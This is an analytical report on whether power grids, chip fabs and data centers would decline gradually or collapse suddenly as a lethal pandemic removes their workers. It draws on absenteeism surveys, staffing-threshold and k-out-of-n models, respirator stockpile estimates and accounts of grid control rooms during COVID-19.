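# How Power Grids, Chip Factories and Data Centers Fail as a Lethal Pandemic Removes Their Workers

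## Gradual decline or sudden collapse: the question and its terms

Power grids, chip factories (fabs) and data centers are heavily automated but still need people. Operators keep the supply of electricity equal to demand, technicians keep chip-making machines within tolerance, and engineers keep servers powered and cool. A pandemic that killed a large share of the population would remove many of these workers quickly and nearly everywhere at once, so few regions could lend replacements to their neighbors. Output might then shrink roughly as the workforce does, or it might hold up for a while and then suddenly stop.

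COVID-19 seems to favor gradual decline. *Operating the Power Grid During a Pandemic* (Chen, Bryson and colleagues, 2022) describes grids in the United States, Europe, India, Australia and Brazil that kept running throughout. *Resilience of electric utilities during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Skarvelis-Kazakos, Van Harte and colleagues) reports that network operators at first warned customers to keep a torch handy, but widespread blackouts never came. Skarvelis-Kazakos and colleagues could not tell whether this was because of the operators' response or because utilities reported fewer outages.

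But COVID-19 mostly kept workers at home for a time rather than killing a large fraction of them, and some facilities appear to need a minimum number of staff. Bienstock and Zenteno (2012), in *Models for managing the impact of an epidemic*, write that power plants and wastewater plants "probably require minimum staff levels to operate at all". According to a 2006 water-industry journal article they cite, about 90% of a water treatment plant's personnel are critical to keeping it running, and a refinery that lost 30% of its staff would have to shut down. Neither figure is supported by a documented shutdown, and both look like planners' estimates, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, though the idea of a minimum staff level deserves more. If a grid runs well with a tenth of its staff at home, that is very little evidence of how it would run with half of them dead.

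### What the workers do

A grid has to match generation to load at every moment. Control rooms do this balancing, and Skarvelis-Kazakos and colleagues stress that real-time operation is not fully automated, because conditions keep changing and people have to respond, above all after a fault. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics page *Power Plant Operators, Distributors, and Dispatchers*, plant operators start and stop generators and regulate their output. Dispatchers monitor the transmission network, issue the switching orders that route current around a line under repair, and respond when a transformer or a line fails. Other crews repair the lines.

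The bureau counted only 43,700 jobs nationwide for plant operators, distributors and dispatchers in 2025, including 8,600 for distributors and dispatchers. Operators and dispatchers typically need several years of on-site training to become fully competent. The bureau expects software to take over some dispatching, such as rerouting power during an outage, but still projects slightly more distributor and dispatcher jobs in 2035 than today.

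The effects of losing field crews appear more slowly than those of an empty control room. Skarvelis-Kazakos and colleagues report that faults from vegetation and poor clearance rose significantly when India's lockdown restricted the movement of the people who monitor transmission lines. Trees had kept growing while fewer people were there to check them.

In a fab, machines print, etch and polish circuits on silicon wafers around the clock, but they depend on technicians. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Semiconductor Processing Technicians*, these workers load wafers into the equipment, set and adjust its controls, repair it during production, and keep temperature, electrical conditions and other process parameters at the right levels. They also inspect wafers for flaws and record the data that engineers use to find the causes of production problems. Because small errors can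 ruin a chip, much of this labor goes into quality rather than volume. Technicians usually train for between a month and a year, much less than grid operators, but the engineers who diagnose the process are a separate group.

Data centers employ fewer people still. Fortune (2026) cites a US Chamber of Commerce estimate of fewer than 200 local jobs at a typical site. The principal developer of one large AI data center in Texas committed to only 57 permanent jobs, though the first phase alone may create about 100, according to Quartz (2026). Technicians install and maintain the hardware, according to Equinix's *How to Speak Like a Data Center Geek* (2025). At Equinix, a data center operator, critical facilities engineers look after the electrical, mechanical and cooling systems the hardware depends on.

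Van Loo (2015), in *Proper Data Center Staffing is Key to Reliable Operations*, recommends that critical facilities keep at least one to two qualified operators on site at all hours to walk the rounds, watch the building's monitoring system and answer alarms. He argues that automation may correct a single fault, but single faults often set off others, and then a person has to step in. Van Loo works for the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers and sells staffing assessments, so it has some interest in the recommendation. His colleague Ascierto (2021), in *Data center staff on-site*, describes an expectation that automation will cut on-site crews to one technician or a handful.

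One of Van Loo's own cases complicates his advice. He describes a working data center where technicians came in two or three days a week and nobody made rounds. Security guards watched the alarms and phoned for help, and spare equipment carried the load until someone arrived. The servers kept running, but the site had less margin for failure. A graph of its output would not have shown this until a fault stopped the servers before a technician could get there.

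### Four shapes

The question can be framed with a graph of output against *workforce availability*, the share of the normal workforce able and willing to work at a given time. *Gradual decline* means that output falls roughly in step with the workforce. A *failure threshold* is a level of workforce loss beyond which a small further loss causes a large drop in output. These two terms allow for at least four curves.

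Apple picking roughly follows the *proportional* curve. Half the pickers bring in about half the apples, and the pace recovers when the others return.

A restaurant that is two cooks short can still feed its customers if the owner pays overtime, calls a staffing agency and takes the fiddly dishes off the menu, but it makes less money. At a *soft threshold* like this, output holds, but the cost of maintaining it rises steeply once the crew falls below a certain size.

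On the *hard step* curve, output is normal down to the minimum crew and zero below it. For example, an airliner that requires two pilots stays at the gate if it has only one. The minimum may come from the law or from the physical work, and the effect is the same in either case.

If a gardener falls ill for three weeks in July, the tomatoes in the greenhouse die, and the gardener's recovery does not bring them back. Engineers use the word *hysteresis* for a system whose state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. Here it means a step that the workers' return does not undo. Skarvelis-Kazakos and colleagues warn of a similar effect in heavy industry, where blackouts could close aluminium smelters for a long time or permanently. A grid that has shut down completely needs a *black start*, a restart without outside power, as well as the return of its crew.

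Early losses give a reliable warning only on the proportional curve. A system with a hard step looks healthier than one in gradual decline until it stops. The COVID-19 record is therefore less conclusive than it seems. Uninterrupted service through modest absence counts against strict proportionality, but it would also be expected under a soft threshold, a hard step or hysteresis.

### The soft threshold as a formula

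Bienstock and Zenteno give the soft threshold an exact form. Their subject is an organization that must decide when to call in emergency staff during an influenza pandemic, so they model the cost of running short:

$$z_t = \max_{1 \le i \le L} \{\sigma_i \omega_t + k_i\}$$

Here $t$ is the time period, say a day, $\omega_t$ is the number of workers available in that period, and $z_t$ is the resulting cost. The formula contains $L$ straight lines, numbered by $i$. Each line has a slope $\sigma_i$ (how much the cost changes with one more worker) and an intercept $k_i$ (its value with no workers). "Max" means that the highest line at any workforce size sets the cost. The first line is flat at zero, since $\sigma_1 = 0$ and $k_1 = 0$. Every later line has a more negative slope and a higher intercept. Together they form a curve of straight segments that is flat when staff are plentiful and gets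 steeper as they disappear.

A hypothetical plant has a normal crew of 100, and its cost is the highest of three lines: zero, $90 - \omega_t$, and $370 - 5\omega_t$. With 95 workers, both sloping lines are below zero, so the cost is zero. With 80 workers, the second line gives a cost of 10. At 70 workers, the second and third lines cross at 20, and each further absence adds five units to the cost instead of one. The cost is 70 with 60 workers and 120 with 50.

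The table sets this plant beside three others of the same size. Two of them have a minimum crew of 60.

| Workers present | Proportional: output | Soft threshold: output (extra cost) | Hard step: output | Hysteresis: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 (0) | 100 | 100 |
| 80 | 80 | 100 (10) | 100 | 100 |
| 60 | 60 | 100 (70) | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 (120) | 0 | 0 |
| 100 again | 100 | 100 (0) | 100 | 0 |

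When nobody is at work, the formula gives a cost equal to the largest intercept, 370 in the example. A finite cost cannot be right for a plant that needs a minimum crew to operate, and Bienstock and Zenteno do not claim it is. They assume that the organization can still buy its output or hire staff from elsewhere, such as a competitor, or reduce its service.

A lethal pandemic undermines that assumption, because the competitor has lost workers too. Bienstock and Zenteno note that in a severe epidemic other organizations may want the same emergency staff. A threshold that is soft when one firm is short of workers may therefore be hard when the whole industry is. Firms can then only reduce service, so output falls after all.

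A threshold can also appear where no rule sets a minimum crew. For services such as hospitals, Bienstock and Zenteno use a queueing model, in which the utilization of the staff is

$$\rho_t = \frac{\zeta_t}{s_t \mu}$$

where $\zeta_t$ is the rate at which work arrives, $s_t$ the number of staff, and $\mu$ the rate at which one person gets through it. Below $\rho_t = 1$ the staff keep up. Above it they fall further behind every day. Suppose a grid suffers eight faults a week and a repair crew can fix one. Ten crews cope comfortably and eight only just. Seven leave one more fault unrepaired each week, and the backlog grows for as long as the shortage lasts.

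In one simulation, a hospital with 20,000 staff started at a utilization of 0.875, so losing one worker in eight would be enough to use up its slack even if no extra patients came. Without emergency staff, utilization peaked at only about 1.05, but it stayed at or above 1 for 28 days. The simulated epidemic killed nobody, and the workers who were absent because of illness came back.

### All the parts, any part, or enough of them

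Whether a facility has a hard step, and where, depends largely on how its parts combine. Reliability engineers call a system *series* if every part must work, as in an old string of Christmas lights that goes dark when one bulb fails. They call it *parallel* if any one part is enough. A textbook chapter from McGraw-Hill (2021) gives the example of a car with front and rear brakes, assuming for simplicity that either pair can stop it. Most crews fall somewhere between and are best modeled as a *k-out-of-n* system, which works as long as at least $k$ of its $n$ parts do. A series system is the special case where $k$ equals $n$, and a parallel system is the case where $k$ is 1.

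Real facilities nest these arrangements. A wafer has to pass through all its processing steps, so the steps are in series, but several technicians may be able to tend the machine at each step. Some grid operators have more than one control room that can run the whole system, as Chen and colleagues describe. These rooms are in parallel, but a shift in each room still needs enough qualified people.

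The standard reliability models only partly fit a pandemic. The US standards institute, NIST, explains in *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"?* that its simple models assume failures are independent, and that its version of k-out-of-n assumes the parts are identical. These assumptions fit workers poorly, because operators who share a control room can infect one another and a dispatcher cannot stand in for a turbine mechanic. The models also apply to parts that nobody repairs, so they fit deaths better than a wave of sick leave, from which workers can return.

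With those cautions, the k-out-of-n system shows why a smooth loss of workers can produce a sharp loss of output. If a shift needs six of its ten qualified people, customers would notice no change after the first four losses. The fifth stops the work, even though that person was no more important than the others and the disease did not speed up.

But a country has many such facilities, and their thresholds may differ. If 100 independent plants all stop abruptly at a workforce loss of 30%, national output disappears at that point. If their thresholds are instead spread evenly between losses of 10% and 60%, about two plants close for each additional percentage point of workers lost within that range, so national output declines gradually even though each plant stops abruptly. The spread helps only while the plants are independent. If some plants need electricity, water or fuel from others,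 an early closure can shut down plants that still have enough staff, which is called a *cascade*.

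## From deaths to missing workers

A facility's output depends on how many people come to work, and in a pandemic many of those who stay away are still alive. Some are sick. Others are nursing a relative or minding children whose school has closed, and others are healthy and free but afraid of catching the disease. Workforce availability, $A$, is therefore a product of four shares:

$$A = a \times h \times c \times w$$

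Here $a$ is the share of the normal workforce that is still alive, $h$ the share of survivors who are not sick, $c$ the share of healthy survivors who are not caring for anyone, and $w$ the share of the remaining workers who are willing to come to work. Each share is a fraction of the people left after the previous one, so the product is exact even when the causes of absence are related (a worker with a sick child may also be the most frightened). Workers in quarantine count as sick because they are also absent.

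Suppose a disease kills a tenth of a utility's workers. At the peak of the outbreak a fifth of the survivors are sick, a tenth of the healthy ones have someone to look after, and a quarter of the rest refuse to come in:

$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.75 = 0.486$$

About half of the workforce is missing. Out of every 100 workers, 10 have died, 18 are sick, about 7 are caring for someone and about 16 are staying away out of fear. Most of the missing workers will eventually return. The table changes only the share who have died and keeps the other three shares the same.

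| Workforce dead | Available at the peak | Available once all survivors return |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 53% | 99% |
| 10% | 49% | 90% |
| 50% | 27% | 50% |

At the peak, a disease that kills 1% of the workforce keeps almost as many workers away as one that kills 10%. In practice the difference would probably be larger, because the deadlier disease would frighten more people into staying home.

Temporary absences can do permanent damage. The plant in the example needs 60 of its 100 workers to run. Deaths leave it with 90, which is enough, but at the peak only 49 come in and it stops. With hysteresis, it may stay shut even when 90 healthy workers have returned.

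Deaths also take away knowledge. In *Electric Power Grids Under High-Absenteeism Pandemics*, Wormuth, Wang and colleagues (2020) describe absence through sickness as the main stress that outbreaks put on utilities, but they call the loss of institutional knowledge a devastating risk. They argue that if enough workers died, a utility would have to spend massive sums to regain what those workers knew. That spending would help only if someone who still had the knowledge could teach it.

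### Would they come?

Researchers have mostly estimated the shares for care and willingness by asking workers what they would do. In *Factors associated with the ability and willingness of essential workers*, Gershon, Magda and colleagues (2010) surveyed more than 1,100 people in Nassau County, outside New York City, between November 2008 and June 2009. The sample covered hospitals, police, fire departments, emergency medical services, public health and prisons, but included no workers from power plants, chip factories or data centers.

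*Less Than Half of Essential Workers Are Willing to Report to Work*, from Columbia University's Mailman School of Public Health, gives the results of the anonymous questionnaire, which asked about a serious pandemic. Of the respondents, 80% would be able to report for duty and 65% would be willing, but fewer than half would be both. Ability depended largely on family obligations, so it corresponds roughly to the example's share for care. Replacing the example's invented figures for care and willingness with the survey's lowers availability from 49% to below 36%.

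Another 12% said they would consider retiring or leaving their jobs rather than report to work, according to CIDRAP News' *Studies explore working in a pandemic, working sick* (2010). Such resignations could turn temporary absences into permanent losses. If a tenth of a workforce died and 12% of the survivors quit, 79% would remain after the pandemic instead of 90%.

The respondents may have been unusually willing to work. Many had worked in the response to the September 11 attacks, and Gershon and colleagues warned that workers elsewhere might be less responsive.

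Other surveys give very different results. *Local public health workers' perceptions toward responding to an influenza pandemic* (Balicer, Omer and colleagues, 2006) surveyed 308 employees of three Maryland health departments and concluded that nearly half were likely to stay away from work. The odds of reporting were 2.5 times as high for clinical staff as for technical and support staff, which is discouraging for infrastructure run by technicians. By contrast, *Health Care Workers' Ability and Willingness to Report to Work* (Stergachis, Garberson and colleagues, 2011) surveyed 9,211 health workers in Washington state and found high levels of both ability and willingness.

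Surveys disagree partly because their questions differ. In *Gauging U.S. Emergency Medical Services Workers' Willingness to Respond to Pandemic Influenza*, a 2009 survey of 586 ambulance and other emergency medical workers, 12% said they would not report for work if asked, and 7% if required. When the question mentioned a risk of infecting their families, 52% were unwilling.

Estimates of absence also depend on how researchers classify partial agreement. In *The analysis of factors affecting municipal employees' willingness to report to work*, respondents rated how far they agreed that they would report during an influenza pandemic. When their agency required them to come, about 11% disagreed and another 12% agreed only "partly". When it only asked, 20% disagreed and another 20% agreed only partly. If those who partly agreed also stayed home, absence from unwillingness alone would be 23%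 under an order and 40% under a request.

There is less evidence about energy workers. The British union Prospect surveyed its members in the energy industry in March 2020, and its *Energy worker survey exposes doubt about resilience* (2020) reports that 48% of more than 1,000 respondents had confidence in their employers' resilience measures. This figure measures trust rather than attendance, but Gershon and colleagues found that workers who trusted their employer to protect them were more willing to come to work, so the result is concerning.

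COVID-19 partly tested these stated intentions. Essential services did not lose half their staff to fear, and power grids kept running. Workers seem to have been braver than they had predicted, or in greater need of their wages. Still, about a third of US water utilities had staff shortages and effects on their operations, according to *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, 2025).

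COVID-19 was a weak test because it killed a small fraction of those who caught it. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) puts its effective global fatality rate at about 0.25%, and most of the dead were past working age. A healthy 40-year-old technician could reasonably accept that risk, but might stay home if one in five infected colleagues were dying.

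During the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014–2016, Liberia's rice yields fell by 12% nationally and by as much as 25% in the worst-affected districts, largely because people feared infection, Mulhall and colleagues report. Ebola is deadlier than pandemic influenza, but far fewer people caught it. The percentages do not carry over to control rooms, where workers have salaries and professional duties, but fear of infection would probably reduce attendance there too.

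### The 40% assumption

US planners expected less absence than the more pessimistic surveys imply. In its mid-2000s influenza plans, the federal government assumed that absence might reach about 40% in the peak weeks of a local outbreak, because of illness, care for sick relatives and fear of infection. The planners expected only about a fifth of working adults to fall ill over the whole outbreak, so much of the absence had to come from care and fear. With almost no deaths, absence would reach about 40% if 90% of workers were well enough to work, 85% of those were free of care duties, and 78% of the remainder were willing to come in.

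The 40% figure has stayed in use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* cites it from the Department of Homeland Security's pandemic plan. During COVID-19 the Edison Electric Institute, the main US utility trade group, told its members that the virus could directly affect as many as 40% of utility workers, Power Magazine reported. The institute listed illness, quarantine and care for family as causes, but not fear. The figure stayed the same even though the causes changed, which suggests that people have copied it more often than they have derived it.

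The planners' estimate of peak absence is best read as a judgment about a severe influenza pandemic, and it seems reasonable for a few bad weeks of one. It would be too low for a disease that killed many workers. If a tenth of the workforce died and the planners' other assumptions held, 46% would be missing at the peak, even if nobody became more frightened.

### Crews that fall ill together

Worker losses fall unevenly around averages such as 40%, because infection spreads between people who share a room and sick people often come to work. CIDRAP News describes a survey at three large US companies in which 793 employees reported a flu-like illness. About 72% of them had worked while their symptoms were severe, for 1.3 days on average.

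The crew of ten in the earlier example needs at least six people. If absence now averages 10% and each person's absence is independent of everyone else's, the crew falls below six on about one shift in 600. If instead the whole crew quarantines together a tenth of the time, it is short on one shift in ten. Average absence is the same, but the shortage is about 60 times as common.

Mulhall and colleagues note that a single infection in a grid control room can send the entire shift into quarantine, so an energy company without a plan could run out of operators in a few weeks. A company with five crews of ten could temporarily lose all fifty people after only five infections, one in each crew, even if all five infected workers survived.

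When losses are very heavy, it can help if absences cluster within crews. At the earlier example's 48.6% availability, independent absences would leave only about a third of crews with six or more people. If the same losses removed some crews entirely and spared the rest, nearly half the crews would be complete. This is a good reason to keep crews apart, or to house some operators on site, even if nobody can stop the disease from spreading within a crew.

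Meat processing gives a rough idea of how much concentration matters. Mulhall and colleagues report labor shortages of 1.9% in US agriculture during COVID-19, but meat processing fell by as much as 40%. People in meat plants stand close together and shout over the machines, which spreads infection. The comparison is only suggestive, because one figure measures labor and the other measures processing, and some plants closed as a precaution.

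The COVID-19 outbreak on the aircraft carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt is a clearer example of a disease stopping work while killing few people. The virus reached the ship in March 2020, when almost 4,800 people were living and working aboard in close quarters. About a quarter of them tested positive and one died. The Navy moved most of the crew ashore on Guam, and the ship did not go back to sea for about two months. In wartime, the Navy might have accepted more risk and sailed sooner.

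The 1918 influenza pandemic was far more lethal in some isolated communities than elsewhere. In Okak, an Inuit mission settlement in Labrador, roughly 200 of about 260 residents died. In Western Samoa, about a fifth of the population died, most of them within weeks. So many people were ill at once that few could fetch water, prepare food or nurse the others, and in Labrador the fires went out. Hunger, thirst and cold probably killed people who would have survived the infection with ordinary care.

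Nobody can now separate those deaths from the ones the virus would have caused anyway, and both populations may have had unusually little immunity. Still, the two cases show why the four shares shouldn't be treated as separate quantities. When enough people are sick on the same day, lack of care turns some temporary absences into deaths. A modern city has more stored food and more nurses than Okak had, but its residents also depend on utility workers to keep the water running.

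### Protecting the people who must come in

Good protective equipment could raise several of the shares at once, because protected workers are less likely to die, fall ill or refuse to come to work. Gopal, the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt and their colleagues note that most people can wait out an outbreak at home only while others supply food, water, power and law enforcement. If too many of those workers are missing, some people run out of necessities and leave home to look for them, which spreads the disease and disrupts services further.

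Gopal and colleagues argue that protective equipment must work and that workers must also believe it works, because those who think the danger is unacceptable will stay home even if cases are falling. Disposable N95 masks would not be enough for a very contagious and lethal disease. These masks should block 95% of fine particles, but in measurements that Gopal and colleagues cite, they blocked 79–90% of coronavirus particles when people wore them correctly and 57–86% when people wore them loosely.

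One proposal is to give vital workers respirators that blow clean air into a space around the face, so that any leak goes outward. The target is a respirator that costs about $200, removes more than 99.97% of infectious particles and does not have to be fitted to each wearer. Existing powered respirators can provide this protection but are expensive, noisy and often uncomfortable. Some workers, such as those who repair cables, would not need one because they can usually work without sharing a room.

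Other researchers prefer elastomeric respirators, which are cheaper and already on the market. These are reusable rubber-like masks with replaceable filters. In *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) recommend stockpiling enough for all vital workers, in versions that also filter exhaled air, and cleaning the air in vital workplaces. The Federation of American Scientists proposes at least one reusable respirator for every critical employee and puts the price of an elastomeric mask at $20 to $40.

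The main question is how well the masks would fit. Gopal and colleagues doubt that most users would get even a tenfold reduction in exposure from elastomeric masks, because employers could not fit-test millions of people. They also cite skin reactions or headaches in over 90% of people who wear tight masks for long periods. By contrast, the Federation of American Scientists says that workers prefer these masks to N95s in risky settings and that one mask can last for thousands of shifts. Nobody has tried either kind of equipment on a national workforce during a highly lethal epidemic. Adding clean indoor air, as Patel and colleagues recommend, at least makes protection less dependent on a perfect seal.

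The United States has too few elastomeric and powered respirators. Mulhall and colleagues estimate that 27 million vital workers would need 33 million of them during the first three months of an extreme pandemic. Hospital, military and national stockpiles hold about 1.5 million. Adding all those in shops, factories and private workplaces brings the total to 7.1 million.

These simulation results rest on market reports, old surveys and guesses about how many masks are usable. But the low end of the estimated need is 16 million and the high end of the total supply is 12 million, so the estimates could be off by a lot and still show a shortage. *Developing Contingency Plans to Protect Vital Sectors in Extreme Pandemics* (Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion in a revised version.

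Mulhall and colleagues' minimum estimate of the vital workforce may be too low. They count only half of essential energy workers as vital because they expect commercial demand to fall, but a grid that delivers half as much electricity may still need nearly all its operators.

Protecting the workers who make and distribute respirators would take about 270,000 units, and national stockpiles hold roughly 440,000. The country could therefore protect those workers first and then expand the supply, if materials and electricity remained available.

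New purchases have been small by comparison. The Center for Health Security's *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators* (2024) recommends a first purchase of 200,000 reusable respirators for about $10 million, which would cover less than 1% of the need that Mulhall and colleagues estimate. The federal government has also been helping states and localities build their own stockpiles since a March 2025 executive order, according to ASPR's *Jurisdictional Stockpile Program*.

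Stored equipment ages, too. NIOSH, the US institute for workplace safety research, suggests that stockpile managers pull 40 respirators at random from each production lot and run three pass/fail tests, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *New NIOSH Bulletin Explains How to Sample and Test Stockpiled Respirators* (2026).

### Working in alternate weeks

Employers can also reduce contact by dividing their staff. In *Essential Workers at Risk*, Amona, Sahoo and colleagues (2025) tested this with SAFE-ABM, an agent-based model that simulates individual people and their contacts. Each run followed 10,000 people in families, schools and workplaces for 120 days. After two weeks of normal life, everyone except essential workers stayed home. In one version all essential workers kept working, and in another they worked alternate weeks in two groups that never met on the job.

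Across 100 runs of each version, deaths averaged about 1,661 when all essential workers kept working and 1,260 when they rotated, a reduction of about 24%. Also quarantining workers with symptoms lowered the average to 1,215, but that further reduction was not statistically significant. Rotation saved lives by preventing infections. Without rotation, about 93% of the population had recovered or died by the last day, compared with 69% with rotation.

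These deaths are for the whole population, so the simulation does not give the number of workers saved. Amona and colleagues chose ranges for transmission, recovery and death that produced plausible-looking outbreaks, rather than calibrating the model to a real epidemic. The simulated disease killed more than one in six of those it infected, which makes the simulation more relevant to a lethal pandemic than a model of COVID-19 would be.

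The simulation does not account for how many workers a site needs to keep operating. With two alternating groups, half of the essential workforce is at home each week, even before anyone falls ill. Hospitals or delivery firms might manage by doing less. A plant that needs 60 of its 100 workers cannot rotate in halves, and one that needs 40 could cover only ten absences in each group of 50. It could fill further gaps with people from the resting group, but mixing the groups would give up some of the protection.

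## Minimum staffing: grid control rooms and nuclear plants

A facility's *minimum staffing* level is the fewest qualified people it needs to run safely or legally. For the plant that needs 60 of its 100 workers, the level is 60. The level is harder to determine at a real site, because the law, good practice and the machinery can each require a different number.

The legal minimum is the smallest crew that a law, a license or a binding standard allows. The safe minimum is the smallest crew that can handle a serious fault at night and still get enough sleep to work the next night. The physical minimum is the smallest crew that can keep the work going at all. An airliner that legally requires two pilots has a physical minimum of one, because if one pilot collapses, the other can land the plane.

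Officials can change a legal staffing minimum overnight, but they can't change the physical minimum. A facility staffed between its safe and physical minimums produces as much as ever but has no margin for handling problems, as in Van Loo's data center where nobody made rounds.

Nobody knows exactly how few workers a grid physically needs to keep running. Automatic controls adjust generators every few seconds and protective relays cut off faulty equipment in a fraction of a second, so an empty control room would probably not cause an instant blackout. The grid would run until a problem arose that needed a person to fix it, which might take days in mild weather or minutes in a storm.

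### Eight weeks in trailers

In March 2020, 37 employees of the New York Independent System Operator (NYISO), the non-profit that runs the state's bulk power grid, volunteered to live at work, according to NYISO's *Grid Operators Isolated but Unified in Keeping New York Lights On* (2020). The group of 31 grid operators, two managers, two facilities staff and two café workers moved into trailers at two control centers about 15 miles apart.

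Seven operators worked each 12-hour shift. The day shift used one center and the night shift used the other, so the two groups never shared a room, and a maintenance worker could disinfect each room while it was empty. Everyone took a COVID-19 test before entering and had their temperature checked twice a day. Operators carried their own telephone handsets in and out. About half of them had served in the Navy, many running reactors on submarines and aircraft carriers, which may have made it easier to find volunteers.

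The arrangement began on March 23 and lasted eight weeks, according to NYISO's *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026). Demand for electricity was unusually low, but a grid needs much the same control room staff at half load as at full load. When demand falls and generators stay online, voltage can rise too far, so the operators spent more of their time holding it down.

Replacing these people would have been slow. NYISO's *A Select Few* reports that a new operator can need several months of training and job shadowing before taking over a control room desk. Hiring adds to the delay, and one recruit started work six months after applying. An epidemic wave could pass through a region in less time.

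The New York experience is good evidence that volunteers can keep a control room running for two months while a virus spreads outside. But the compound depended on outsiders for food, laboratory tests and supplies. A deadlier disease would also give operators a stronger reason to stay with their families, though it would make an uninfected compound more attractive.

### The industry's guide

US utilities shared advice of this kind through the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (ESCC), a body of utility executives and trade association heads that works with the federal government. Its *Assessing and Mitigating the Novel Coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2021) sets out six scenarios for a company with a primary and a backup control room.

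| Scenarios | Who is infected | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | One operator, at one site or at both | Screen staff, reduce planned field work, prepare substitutes |
| 3 and 4 | A shift, at one site or at both | House the healthy shifts on site |
| 5 and 6 | Much of the staff, at one site or at both | House the whole operation on site and perhaps borrow operators |

A backup control room protects a company less well against an infection than against a fire, because an infection can reach the staff in both rooms. ESCC therefore recommends that companies isolate one complete, healthy shift and hold it in reserve in case they cannot otherwise meet minimum staffing. They should not take workers from this shift to fill single gaps elsewhere, because they would then lack a full team that can take over.

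A company that isolates its operators too early may be unable to keep it up for as long as necessary, but if it waits until the virus is widespread and tests are scarce, it may lock an infected person in with everyone else. Several companies planned to isolate operators once the available staff fell to one and a half times the minimum, which would mean acting at 60% availability if the minimum was 40% of the staff. Another company based its decision on infection in the surrounding community, with isolation optional at 10% and mandatory at 20%.

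The guide also suggests enlarging the pool of operators with retirees, supervisors, trainers and engineers who have the right skills, after refresher courses and simulations. Except in extreme circumstances, these substitutes should only monitor the system and leave certified operators to run it. Companies can also reduce operators' work by postponing planned switching and moving administrative tasks out of the control room.

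Utilities can also borrow workers from each other through mutual aid, a system normally used after storms. It worked well for repair crews during the storms of 2020, and COVID-19 precautions caused no significant delays. Control room operators are harder to borrow because companies customize their software heavily, use their own jargon and operating procedures, and rely on operators who know where the important loads are. A borrowed operator also brings a risk of infection. The best candidates work for neighboring utilities under the same regional coordinator or already use the same software. In a few places, a neighbor might be able to help remotely.

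An earlier version of the guide said that a company unable to meet its minimum with healthy people should set aside one control room for operators with confirmed infections, rather than leave positions empty. The 2021 version keeps this option for extreme situations that nothing else can solve.

### How hard a test COVID-19 was

Chen and colleagues found that grids on several continents kept running through COVID-19, but control rooms had taken precautions long before they were close to minimum staffing. The record is therefore better evidence of how well the precautions work than of what happens when a control room runs out of people.

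Lower demand also helped. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19* (2020) reports that electricity demand in many US states fell by 9–13% in March and April 2020. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, was more worried about the months ahead. It warned of illness and quarantine among workers, and of supply problems if utilities kept putting off maintenance.

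Power plants had less experience with long staff shortages than with storms. *Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19) Overview*, from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), explains that many plants had emergency staffing plans for shorter events, but these plans didn't necessarily focus on minimum staffing. Some plants had earlier set a trigger for isolating their staff, such as losing 40% of their control room operators. In 2020 some utilities acted well before reaching their old triggers, and others set new triggers but never used them.

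The plants' schedules varied a lot. Some put two shifts in hotels for 14 days while two more waited at home. One utility divided its operators and maintenance staff into five teams. Two worked 12-hour shifts for two weeks, two rested on standby, and the fifth came in only for emergencies. Others kept operators on their usual rotation but sent half the maintenance crew home. Maintenance, unlike operation, can wait for a few weeks, but the delayed work still has to be done.

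### Thirty-one operators and fourteen seats

The New York numbers make a convenient illustration of how a threshold arises, though the following example is not a model of NYISO. Suppose a control room has 31 qualified operators and needs seven on each of two 12-hour shifts. It must find 14 people a day, so it is a k-out-of-n system with $k = 14$ and $n = 31$. If each operator is available with probability $A$, independently of the others, the chance of filling every seat is

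$$P = \sum_{j=14}^{31} \binom{31}{j} A^j (1-A)^{31-j}$$

In this formula, $j$ is the number of operators available, and $\binom{31}{j}$ is the number of ways to choose $j$ of the 31. Each term is the chance that exactly $j$ are available, and the sum covers every case with at least 14. The last column of the table shows the chance that ten such rooms, each with its own staff, can all fill their seats on the same day.

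| Availability | One room fills its seats | All ten rooms do |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 60% | 97% | 72% |
| 50% | 76% | 7% |
| 40% | 34% | about 1 in 50,000 |
| 30% | 5% | practically zero |

The chance that the control room can fill its seats barely changes as operator availability falls from 100% to 70%, when it can still fill them on 999 days out of 1,000. The chance then drops to one in three at 40% availability. At 50%, an average of 15 or 16 operators can come in, which is enough, but slightly more absences than average can leave the room short.

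If a region needs all ten rooms, the chance of staffing them falls earlier and more steeply. At 50% availability, any single room will probably have enough staff, but at least one of the ten almost certainly won't.

The example is too generous in one way, because 14 operators who cover 14 seats never get a day off. People can do that for a week or two. If everyone needs one day off in three, the room needs 21 operators rather than 14, and the chance of having enough at 60% availability falls from 97% to 25%. A room that looks comfortable for a fortnight may be well below its safe minimum over three months. (A company that used the one-and-a-half-times trigger would also start isolating its staff at 21, which seems about right.)

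### Neighbors, waivers and clusters

The calculation assumes that each room uses only its own operators. If the ten rooms shared operators freely, they would have 310 people for 140 seats. At 50% availability, the chance of filling every seat would then rise from 7% to about 96%, because a shortage in one room usually coincides with a surplus in another. At 40%, it would still be only about 4%. Sharing can cover chance shortages in individual rooms but not a general lack of operators, so the chance of filling every seat would fall more steeply as availability drops. Each room's custom software and the need for local knowledge would prevent free sharing, at least at first.

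Some neighbors could take over work instead of lending people. The ESCC guide says local transmission and distribution centers can temporarily handle certain balancing tasks for a regional operator. This helps only while those centers have staff to spare.

Companies and regulators could also accept fewer operators. If the control room in the example ran with five people per shift instead of seven, it would need ten a day. The chance of finding them would rise from 34% to 86% at 40% availability, and from 5% to 46% at 30%. Somebody would surely try this in an emergency, but it would leave a smaller crew to respond when a storm brings down several lines at once. The guide warns against assuming that regulators will waive every certification rule, even in the worst emergency.

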